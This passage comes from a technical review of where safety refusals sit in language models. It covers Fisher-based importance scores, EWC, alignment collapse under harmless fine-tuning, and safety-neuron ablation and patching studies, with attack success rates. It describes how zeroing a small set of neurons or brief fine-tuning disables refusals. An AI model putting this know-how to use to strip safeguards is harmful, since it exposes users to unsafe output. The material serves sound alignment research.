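Many programs take a further shortcut by squaring the summed gradient of a batch of examples. Gradients with opposite signs on different examples then cancel, as they do in signed averages for gradient attribution. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found this shortcut in two popular software libraries and thinks it is probably the most widely used way to compute Fisher information in continual learning.

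### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the use of Fisher scores to protect an old skill while a network learns a new one. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains on the loss

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ is its diagonal Fisher score on that task, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights with higher scores. Apart from the factor λ, it is the diagonal version of ½ΔᵀFΔ.

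They also gave a statistical justification. If the model fits the old data well only when a weight is close to a certain value, those data are strong evidence about that weight, and its Fisher score is high. If many values would fit about equally well, the score is low, and training on the new task can change the weight more freely.

They first tested EWC on handwritten digits, creating new tasks by shuffling the pixels in different ways. Ordinary training on a second task made the network forget the first. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and remembered the first. On sets of ten Atari games, an agent trained without EWC never learned to play more than one. With EWC, it learned several, though it didn't match ten agents trained separately.

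In another experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the scores by adding random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise that mostly spared the high-scoring weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the scores did carry information about importance. They also added noise only where the Fisher matrix implied it would have no effect, but this did as much damage as the noise that mostly spared high-scoring weights. The researchers concluded that their method was "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant", which means low scores were less reliable than high ones.

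van de Ven tested how much the method of computing the scores matters. He used EWC to train a small image network on five tasks in turn, each with two classes from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and averaged the results over 30 runs:

| Fisher scores used in EWC | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact, all training images | 84.91% |
| Exact, 500 images per task | 84.57% |
| One label per image, drawn from the model's probabilities | 83.77% |
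| Empirical, correct label only | 83.28% |
| Empirical, squared by batch | 83.38% |
| No EWC | 69.53% |

All the versions helped a great deal. The exact version did best, by about a point, but the standard errors were about 0.7 points, so this ranking is much less certain than the benefit of EWC. The raw Fisher scores differed more. On an easier set of tasks, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. Fisher scores from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies used the same method.

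### Why a firmly learned behavior can have a low score

A model can have a low Fisher score for a weight because the weight is irrelevant, or because the model has learned the behavior so firmly that a small change has little effect. In the toy model, the second case is easy to see as refusal becomes more certain:

| Probability of refusing | True Fisher, p(1 − p) | Empirical Fisher with a refusal target, (1 − p)² |
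|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

Between the first row and the last, the true score falls about 25-fold and the empirical score falls 2,500-fold. The empirical score falls faster because it uses only the refusal, whose slope is nearly zero by the last row. The true score also includes the rare compliant answer, whose slope is close to −1.

The low score is accurate for small changes. Lowering w by 0.1 reduces the probability of refusing from 0.5 to 0.475 in the first row, but only from 0.99 to 0.989 in the last. Like the slope in gradient attribution, however, the score understates the effect of a large change. Lowering w enough to reduce the probability from 0.99 to 0.5 produces a divergence of 0.64, while the local formula predicts only 0.10.

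Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identified this as a reason why EWC often performs poorly. They derived the same (p − y)² factor for the final layer of an image classifier, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the classifier is confident and correct, this factor is close to zero for every class, so EWC does little to protect the weights that produce the right answer. The effect also appeared outside classification in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), where Fisher scores computed after training had converged made the EWC penalty about 10,000 times smaller than the ordinary loss, too small to have any practical effect. Computing the scores earlier in training, while the gradients were still sizable, solved the problem.

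Liu and Chang's solution is to reverse the sign of the scores that the network turns into probabilities, but only while computing importance. In the toy model, this changes a refusal probability of 0.99 into 0.01, so the importance score becomes (1 − 0.01)², or about 0.98. Importance then grows as the model becomes more confident. They report much better retention of old tasks in image classifiers and in models that answer questions about images, but they did not test refusals. The reversed score no longer measures how much a small weight change would alter the model's answers, so the formula ½ΔᵀFΔ doesn't apply to it.

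This is a particular problem for alignment because developers train models to refuse openly harmful requests almost every time. A ranking that combines refusals with less consistent behaviors could place the weights that produce the most consistent refusals near the bottom.

### A Fisher penalty for preserving alignment

In *AlignGuard-LoRA*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) adapt the EWC penalty to LoRA fine-tuning. They compute an empirical Fisher matrix, take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and split each LoRA update into the part along those directions and the rest. They call the first part alignment-critical and penalize it according to its Fisher sensitivity.

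In the paper's two-dimensional example, the Fisher matrix has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the penalty is 9Δ₁² + Δ₂². A change of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the penalty in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. Two further penalties stabilize the rest of the update and discourage overlap between the two parts.

AlignGuard-LoRA tested its method on a Llama 3 model with DriftCheck, its own set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts. Standard LoRA made the model refuse fewer unsafe prompts and write more toxic text. The method reduced this deterioration by up to 50%, with similar performance on ordinary language tasks.

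However, Das and colleagues compute the Fisher matrix from the loss on the new task, so its top eigenvectors are the directions that most affect that task, which may not be the ones that most affect refusal. They checked the connection by projecting LoRA updates onto these directions, and found that even small components along the most sensitive ones reduced refusals considerably. This supports using those directions for the tasks they tested, but the method is still less direct than measuring sensitivity on refusals. As with Safe LoRA, some of the benefit may come simply from making the update smaller.

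### How harmless training could drift into sensitive directions

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, although it should rarely affect them if they are sensitive to only a few directions. In a model with n weights, a random update has on average only d/n of its squared length in any given set of d directions, which is about one part in eight million for 1,000 sensitive directions and eight billion weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for how an update that initially avoids the sensitive directions could still end up moving along them.

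They define the damage to a behavior as the drop in the average log-probability of ideal answers. They first assume that the aligned model already gives each ideal answer with exactly the right probability. The damage then equals the KL divergence between the aligned model and the later one, so for small changes it is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. Their argument requires three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The behavior's Fisher matrix has a small number of large eigenvalues, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
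- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient of the new task is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions, so the first steps barely touch them.
- **Curvature coupling.** As training changes the other weights, the new task's gradient turns toward the sensitive directions. A number γ measures the strength of this turn, giving more weight to the directions with higher Fisher sensitivity.

An example with two weights, a and s, shows the mechanism. Suppose both start at zero, refusals depend only on s, and the loss on the new task is −a − as. The slope of the loss with respect to s is zero at first, so training begins by raising only a. Once a is above zero, raising s also lowers the loss, so s starts to rise too. After a short training time t, a is about t and s is about t²/2. If the damage to refusals is 50s², it is 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time makes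 the damage 16 times as large.

Springer and colleagues generalize this with a second-order expansion of the path that training takes:

Δ(t) ≈ −t · g + ½t² · Hg

Here g is the new task's gradient at the aligned model, and the matrix H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first term is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, so the drift into them comes mainly from the second term, which grows as t². Damage grows with the square of the drift, so it grows as t⁴, with a lower bound of about γ²t⁴/8, minus smaller corrections. If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, the damage grows as t², which is faster early in training.

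These corrections matter because the bound applies only to early training. The error in the estimate ½ΔᵀFΔ can grow with the cube of the distance the weights have moved. That distance is roughly proportional to t, so the error can be as large as some multiple of t³, which exceeds any multiple of t⁴ when t is small enough. Any slight initial overlap with the sensitive directions can also offset the drift for a while. Once the weights have moved far, the expansion itself fails. The bound therefore guarantees damage only if, for some period in between, the t⁴ term has outgrown the corrections and the expansion still holds. The two-weight example avoids the cubic error because its refusals don't depend on a.

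The theory also assumes smooth losses and plain gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, while developers usually fine-tune with AdamW. Springer and colleagues relax two of their assumptions in appendices. The aligned model need not be perfect if a weaker condition on the damage holds. The sensitive directions may also rotate during training if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

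They describe the damage as inevitable under their conditions, but it is unclear how often those conditions hold. They did not measure the coupling, because the second-order calculation this requires takes too much compute for large models. The result does not cover later training, so it is compatible with the runs in which Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety fall and then recover.

They did test the first condition. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed those for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, and built a Fisher matrix from the result. In every type of matrix and every layer, the eigenvalues fell off steeply. However, 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so most of the 4,096 had to be zero whatever the model was like. The steep decline among the remaining ones is better evidence, though it would need a comparison with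 other behaviors to show anything special about safety. (The same Fisher matrices provide an overlap score, with which Springer and colleagues tried to forecast which datasets would do damage.)

They also conclude that defenses which keep updates away from sensitive directions offer only temporary protection. This conclusion applies to a defense that checks the gradient once at the start. A defense that removes the same directions from every update prevents the weights from drifting along them, even if the gradient changes direction, but other directions may become sensitive as training proceeds.

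### Sharpness before and after harmless fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues measured how the Fisher matrix changes when a model learns to refuse more firmly and then loses its refusals. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned, and trained it further on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. At each stage, they computed a block-wise empirical Fisher from 100 of the harmful requests, with refusals as the target answers. For comparison, they did the same for a model trained on SciQ, a set of science questions.

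In the starting model, the Fisher matrix for refusals was more concentrated than the one for science questions (SciQ). The largest eigenvalues held 49% of the total across the top 64 in each block, compared with 27% for SciQ. This comparison is stronger evidence of a low-rank structure than a steep decline in the refusal eigenvalues alone. But refusals tend to use the same few phrases, while answers to science questions vary. Similar target answers produce similar gradients, which could account for some or all of the difference. The effective ranks were also not far apart, at 8 for refusals and 11 for SciQ.

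The extra safety training reduced the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. Guo and colleagues interpret this as alignment flattening the geometry of safety. There may be a simpler reason. In the toy model, the empirical score also falls a hundredfold when the probability of refusing rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The 100 requests came from the same dataset used for the safety training, so the model should have become very confident about refusing them. The eigenvalue may therefore have dropped because the model learned these refusals well, without any change in which weights produce them.

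Fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples then raised the sharpness of the final layer's MLP output matrix 11.2-fold, compared with only about 1.2-fold for the SciQ model. In the middle layers, the sharpness for refusals kept falling. A general loss of confidence in refusing would tend to raise sharpness throughout the network, so it can't easily explain this pattern. Something specific to the final layers seems to have changed. Still, the researchers measured the rise after the refusals had weakened, so it could be a result of the damage as well as a cause.

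The loss of refusals was severe in both model families, as this table of attack success rates shows. The rows with extra refusals refer to models that Guo and colleagues trained on 256 or about 10,000 additional examples:

| Model | Before | After 100 examples: full fine-tuning | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% |
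| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% |

ASAM is a training method that favors weights around which the loss is flat. If sharpness causes the damage, reducing it should help. ASAM did help, especially in Qwen. LoRA helped more, but the LoRA versions of Llama still had attack success rates of 31% to 59% after 5,000 examples. Both methods also preserved more of Llama's general knowledge, so they may have helped simply by changing the model less.

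Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. That description fits Qwen, but the Llama model with the 85.7% attack success rate also fell from 66.5% to 52.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over chance. Refusals declined more than knowledge did, but in Llama the damage extended well beyond refusals.

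### Where the refusals went

To see whether the refusals had disappeared or something else had overridden them, Guo and colleagues looked at the activations of the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals. They turned the activations in each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. They then calculated what they call the refusal margin, which is the highest score for a token that begins a refusal minus the highest score for one that begins a compliant answer. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher.

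The activation-patching test copied activations only at the position where the model writes its first token. Patching the fine-tuned model's final layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's refusal margin. The reverse patch made the aligned model's margin negative.

A patch in the final layer was almost certain to work, because after that layer the model only rescales the activations and converts them to token scores. The 96.9% figure is therefore weak evidence about where the damage occurred. The results for earlier layers are more informative. If fine-tuning had changed only the early layers, patching a middle layer should have restored much of the margin. Instead, the effect grew with depth and became dominant only at the end, which suggests that late computation matters. But the later layers also read from the rest of the prompt, which the patch did not cover, so some of the change could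 have reached the first token from there.

Training on just ten safety examples repaired the damage from 100 harmless examples, bringing the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families. Fifty safety examples were enough to repair the damage from 5,000 harmless ones. Forcing answers to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also helped, without changing any weights. It reduced the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000.

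The quick recovery fits Guo and colleagues' view that refusals rely on what a model learned about harm in pretraining, and it would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had erased that knowledge. But ten examples might also teach a model to refuse almost anything. The researchers checked for side effects using tests with fixed answer options, which may not show whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests. The forced opening is weaker evidence, because almost any language model is likely to continue an opening apology with a refusal.

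### Can a score computed before fine-tuning stay valid?

The 11.2-fold rise in the final layer's sharpness took about 25 training steps, or five passes through 100 examples. A developer relying on a measurement from the aligned model would have underestimated that layer's sharpness by a factor of about ten by the end of the run. Sharpness fell in the middle layers, so even a ranking of the layers could go out of date. It is less clear whether the ranking of individual weights also changes, because Guo and colleagues compared only the largest eigenvalues. One could find out by comparing the highest-scoring weights before and after fine-tuning.

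EWC partly avoids the problem by keeping the weights near the values at which it measured their Fisher scores. For firmly learned refusals, though, those scores are so low that the penalty for moving the weights is weak. Raising λ strengthens that penalty, but it also strengthens the penalty on every other weight and makes the new task harder to learn.

A developer could also recompute the scores during fine-tuning, but this requires a set of harmful requests and extra computation. In the toy model, a recomputed score would rise from 0.0099 to 0.25 as the probability of refusing fell from 0.99 to 0.5. The protection would therefore become strong only after the model had lost much of its tendency to refuse. If the developer already has harmful requests, it is simpler to test periodically whether the model still refuses them.

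After fine-tuning, a researcher can measure sensitivity at several points between the old and new weights, much as Arora and colleagues averaged slopes between the aligned and base models. Before fine-tuning, only the starting weights are available. Fisher scores computed there describe which small changes would disturb refusals, but calculating ½ΔᵀFΔ also requires Δ, the weight change that fine-tuning will produce, which depends on the new data.

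## Ablation and patching: what safety-neuron studies show

Slopes and Fisher scores predict what a small change to a model would do. In ablation and patching, researchers change part of the model, usually by a large amount, and measure how the model then behaves. This avoids the errors of a local estimate, but the result depends on what they substitute for the part they removed.

### Four ways to intervene on a neuron

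Suppose a neuron multiplies a single input by a single weight. (Real neurons combine many inputs.) On a certain harmful prompt, the aligned model has an input of 5 and a weight of 1.2, so the neuron's activation is 6. The base model has an input of 4 and a weight of 1.1, so its activation is 4.4. The aligned model's average activation over a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts is 3. To find out whether refusing depends on this neuron, a researcher can replace the 6 in several ways:

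| Intervention on the aligned model | New activation | What it would mean if refusals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Refusing requires the neuron, including whatever it learned in pretraining |
| Mean ablation | 3 | Refusing requires the neuron's response to this particular prompt |
| Restoring the base weight | 1.1 × 5 = 5.5 | Refusing requires the change that training made to this weight |
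| Patching from the base model | 4.4 | Refusing requires the combined effect of the changes to this weight and to earlier layers |

Restoring weights to their base values is the only way to test a specific part of the alignment delta. Arora and colleagues did this with 1% of Llama's weights, but the main studies of "safety neurons" use zeroing or patching instead.

Zeroing a neuron can also do damage unrelated to the information it carries. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing an activation both deletes information about the prompt and inserts a new value, which may disrupt later layers. They searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced the activation of each component of GPT-2 Small, using sentences that the model should complete with the right person's name. For the median attention head or MLP block, the best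 constant did 11.1% of the damage from zeroing and 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation. All three constants delete the same information, so most of the damage from zeroing came from the inserted value. Single neurons may be less sensitive to the inserted value than whole heads and blocks.

Mean ablation deletes whatever varies across the prompts chosen for the average and keeps whatever they share, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If a researcher averages over harmful prompts only, the average still signals that the prompt is harmful, so the model may keep refusing even if the neuron matters. Including harmless prompts weakens that signal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favors copying the activation from another prompt, because the model naturally produces that value.

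### Patching aligned activations into an unaligned model

Activation patching can test for sufficiency, by restoring a behavior, or for necessity, by breaking it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the two tests can give different answers. Suppose a model refuses only if one neuron detects a dangerous topic and another detects a request for instructions. Disrupting either neuron stops the refusal, so both are necessary. But if both are disrupted, restoring just one doesn't bring the refusal back, so neither is sufficient on its own.

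Researchers usually patch a model as it predicts a single word, but judging safety requires a whole answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues adapted the method to longer answers in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), later retitled *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations, then used DPO to make the models prefer harmless answers.

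They looked for MLP neurons that behaved differently before and after DPO. The model from before DPO answered 200 prompts, and both models then read those same prompts and answers. Each neuron's score is

score = √(average of (a_before − a_after)²)

where a_before and a_after are its activations in the two models, and the average covers all the answer tokens. If each model had read its own answers instead, the activations could have differed just because the words did.

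To test the highest-scoring neurons, they generated new answers one token at a time:

1. The DPO model reads the prompt and the answer so far, and the researchers record the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. The model from before DPO reads the same text, with the recorded activations copied into those neurons.
3. This patched model predicts the next token, which the researchers add to the answer before repeating the process.

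They patched 20,000 neurons, which is 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Chen and colleagues report that this recovered over 90% of the DPO model's safety performance. That figure needs some care, because they measured safety with a cost score, which is lower for safer answers and can be negative. On one test set, BeaverTails, Gemma scored −8.2 before DPO, −12.6 with patching and −13.6 after DPO. The patched score is 93% of the DPO score, but patching closed only 81% of the gap between the two models. The table gives the share of the gap that patching closed on each test set, calculated from their scores:

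| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

The effect is still large, and it also appeared on test sets the researchers didn't use to find the neurons. Patching the same neurons in the original base models closed 63% to 67% of the larger gap on BeaverTails.

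Chen and colleagues ran several controls. Patching 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. Patching lower-ranked neurons had much less effect than patching the top ones. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the lists of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%, so the choice of neurons depended little on the seed.

But random neurons are a weak control. The method picks the neurons whose activations differ most between the two models, so copying a random neuron's activation hardly changes anything. A stronger control would copy activations that differ just as much for reasons unrelated to safety.

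### What the patches carry with them

Chen and colleagues trained their models with (IA)³, a method that freezes the original weights and learns factors that scale activations. They applied it only to the MLPs, with one factor per neuron, so the whole alignment delta for Llama-2 7B is a list of about 350,000 numbers. They could easily have ranked the neurons by how much their factors changed. The activation score instead combines the change in a neuron's own factor with the effects of all the changes in earlier layers.

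A patched activation includes those earlier effects, especially in Llama-2 and Mistral, where most of the safety neurons were in the later layers. So, as with Guo and colleagues' patches, the result doesn't show which weights were responsible. One could test the neurons' own weights by giving only those 20,000 neurons their scaling factors from the DPO model and leaving the other factors unchanged. If the model became nearly as safe as the DPO model, that part of the delta would be sufficient.

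As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it is also unclear whether the result holds for ordinary fine-tuning, which can change both what a neuron responds to and how strongly it responds.

### Neurons shared by safety and helpfulness

The same method can find the neurons that change when DPO trains a model for something other than safety. Chen and colleagues trained models to be more helpful and found that about 15,000 of the top neurons were also among the top safety neurons. They then patched only those shared neurons.

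Copying activations from the helpful Llama-2 model into the safe one raised the safe model's helpfulness score by 9.3 but made its cost score worse by 9.7. Copying in the other direction improved the helpful model's cost score by 12.9 and lowered its helpfulness score by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern. The researchers think this may explain why safety training often makes models less helpful, since safety and helpfulness require different activations in the same neurons.

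Most of these neurons can make a model either safer or more helpful, depending on their activations, so a list of neurons is not enough to specify an aligned behavior. Training for reasoning or for extracting information from text changed rather different neurons, which suggests that the shared neurons are not simply those that change most easily under any training. This is some evidence that Ponkshe and colleagues' explanation for the top directions of a delta does not extend to neurons, though the methods are very different.

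The neurons' outputs were also hard to interpret. When Chen and colleagues checked which words the top safety neurons in Llama-2 made more likely, they found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing obviously related to safety.

### Finding neurons by deactivating them

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, use a broader definition of a neuron, which covers any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention blocks. They measure a neuron's importance for a harmful request x as

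importance = ‖h_without(x) − h(x)‖

where h is the output of the neuron's layer and h_without is the same output with the neuron's weights set to zero. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its importance exceeds a threshold on every harmful request in a set. Unlike SNIP, this score needs no example answers. Testing neurons one at a time would be slow, so Zhao and colleagues calculate the effects of many neurons in parallel, using an approximation for those in attention blocks.

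They then zeroed about 0.5% of the neurons in three aligned models. The ability score in this table is the average of a general knowledge test and a math test:

| Model | ASR: original | ASR: random neurons zeroed | ASR: safety neurons zeroed | Ability: original | Ability: safety neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% | 36.5% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% | 70.6% | 67.6% |
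| Mistral 7B Instruct | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% | 51.4% | 50.3% |

The researchers judged answers by keywords, which can count gibberish as a successful attack. But the models still solved nearly as many math problems, so gibberish is unlikely to explain the higher attack success rates. The higher rates are good evidence that refusing requires something in these neurons.

It is less clear why the method finds neurons so specific to safety. The importance score measures how much zeroing a neuron disturbs its layer, not how much it affects refusal, so a neuron that matters for all text would also score as important on every harmful request. The basic method has no step that removes such neurons. When Zhao and colleagues excluded neurons that were also important for Wikipedia text, as part of a defense, they reported having too few left to protect the model fully. Given that overlap, it is surprising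 that zeroing the whole list did so little harm to other abilities. The random neurons used as a control disturb their layers less by design, so a more useful control would be to zero neurons that are equally important for harmless requests.

In Llama-2, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention blocks, which Chen and colleagues did not examine. Zeroing those in the first 10 layers almost eliminated refusals in Llama-2 and Mistral, and zeroing those in the first 16 layers did the same in Llama-3. Zeroing backward from the last layer had this effect only when it covered nearly all of them. Early neurons may matter because later layers rely on them to recognize a harmful request, which the model may have learned to do in pretraining.

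The safety neurons also varied with the language of the requests. Across English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, the lists for any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that safety does not transfer between languages. But *Who Transfers Safety?* reports that a very small set of shared neurons regulates safety across languages. Both findings could be true, since a small overlap may contain some of the most important neurons.

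### Does training turn off a few toxic neurons?

Two studies of toxicity examine more directly how a weight change produces an aligned behavior. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO on about 24,600 pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations. The model's average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke abuse fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

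Lee, Bai and colleagues had already found MLP neurons whose outgoing weights made toxic words more likely. Scaling up the outgoing weights of just one such neuron and subtracting them from the model's final activations lowered toxicity to 0.305. Yet DPO barely changed the toxic neurons' weights. Every set of weights they compared, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Restoring the toxic neurons' base weights would therefore probably do almost nothing, although they did not test this.

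The toxic neurons became less active because their inputs had changed. DPO had made tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers, which together moved the residual stream away from the region that activates the toxic neurons. We would normally call many of these earlier neurons inactive. In GPT-2, however, an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation rather than exactly zero, so changing its outgoing weights still has a small effect. For example, if a neuron's activation is −0.1 and one of its outgoing weights falls by 0.002, its output rises by 0.0002. If 10,000 neurons do this, the total rises by 2. Ranking weights by the size of their change would not single out any of these weights.

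Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the weight changes are small and widespread, but dispute how they reduce toxicity. If DPO works mainly by quieting the toxic neurons, then quieting only those neurons in the original model should have a similar effect. They tested this by taking the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity in each of four models and setting them to their average activations after DPO:

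| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

The toxic neurons account for only a small part of the change, especially in Llama and Gemma. Intervening on a few neurons can reduce toxicity even if training reduced it in a different way.

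Yang, Sondej and colleagues then looked at all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of them contributed less to toxicity than before, and the rest contributed more. They divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether each neuron pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation was originally positive or negative. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2, 0.278 in Llama, 0.260 in Gemma and 0.138 in Mistral. These scores were lower than DPO's in two models and close to DPO's in the others.

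That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers patched only neurons that had moved away from toxicity. Patching more than half of a model's neurons on this basis was very likely to make it less toxic. In a better test of their explanation, they changed the activations of 55% of Llama's neurons by only 1% each, in directions that should reduce toxicity, without using the DPO model's activations. This lowered Llama's toxicity score to 0.241, the same as DPO, though its text matched reference sentences somewhat less well. Many small shifts can therefore be enough to reduce toxicity.

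These results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who patched about 80 times as many neurons as the 256 toxic ones and chose them by how much their activations changed. Their set was five percent of neurons, which is large enough that its effect could come from thousands of modest contributions. The toxicity experiments also used models that only continue a text, and a model can avoid abusive words without making the kind of decision that refusing involves.

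### When other components compensate

Ablating one component can understate its importance because others may take over. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads, which contribute little until another head stops working. They cite a finding from *The Hydra Effect* that such compensation restores about 70% of the lost effect. If a head normally adds 10 to a word's score and other components add 7 when it is gone, ablation shows a drop of only 3. The other components compensate immediately, without further training.

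Compensation is one reason to ablate neurons in groups. It might also explain why, as Zhao and colleagues zeroed more neurons in Llama-2, attacks rarely succeeded at first but succeeded much more often once about 0.3% of the neurons were zeroed. Backup neurons could keep refusals going until too many of them fail. But the jump could also occur without backups, because the model's preference for refusing may weaken steadily with no visible effect until a compliant answer becomes more likely than a refusal.

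Similar caution applies to restoring base weights. Even if resetting a few weights has no effect on refusals, the changes fine-tuning made to those weights may still contribute to refusals alongside many other changes.

### Does finding a behavior tell us where to change it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model stores information also identifies which weights to edit. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

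They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a prompt about the Space Needle's location, they added noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made the model very unlikely to answer "Seattle". They then copied in the original activations from a few neighboring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. A large recovery suggests those layers carry the fact. They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a false answer.

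Tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict whether editing that layer would work. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so this comparison left little variation in scores for tracing to explain. They therefore also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest this is because many layers can store a fact, so an edit in one layer can override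 what the model stores in another.

The same could be true of refusals. Even if a set of neurons produces them, later fine-tuning might override those neurons by changing weights elsewhere, much as Wei and colleagues suggested.

These numbers may not transfer to refusals. Hase and colleagues studied short factual statements in models with at most six billion parameters, and their main experiments located facts by layer rather than by neuron. Refusal also has to work for a huge range of requests, so it may be harder to override with a change in one place. ROME searches for a weight change that produces a particular answer, whereas harmless fine-tuning does not aim to stop refusals. Perhaps changes to many different weights could override refusals, but ordinary fine-tuning changes only some of those weights in a way that does so.

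Some evidence also suggests that locating the weights that affect safety can help with alignment. Qi, Wu and colleagues taught a base model to refuse by training only the weights with the highest ESI scores. Unlike causal tracing, ESI estimates how changing a weight would affect safety, which is closer to what a developer needs to know before editing a model.

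## Whether the scores pick the same weights

Update magnitude, gradient attribution, Fisher information and ablation each describe the effect of a different change to a model. Two of them can therefore rank the same weights in opposite orders and both be correct. This can happen even in a model with only three weights.

### Three weights and several rankings

Suppose a model has three weights, A, B and C, that don't interact, and alignment training has brought its loss on refusals to a minimum. Moving one weight by a distance d in either direction then raises the loss by ½ · h · d², where h is the curvature of the loss along that weight.

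| Weight | Base value | Aligned value | Alignment change | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4 |

Update magnitude ranks the weights B, C, A. Curvature, which Fisher information measures for small changes to a model's answers, ranks them A, C, B, the exact reverse. Ablation can give either order, depending on what the researcher puts in place of the aligned value. The next table shows how much the loss rises under two kinds of ablation and after two possible runs of later fine-tuning:

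| Weight | Set to zero | Returned to base value | Later update (0.02, 1.0, 0.1) | Later update (0.3, 0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 1.28 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

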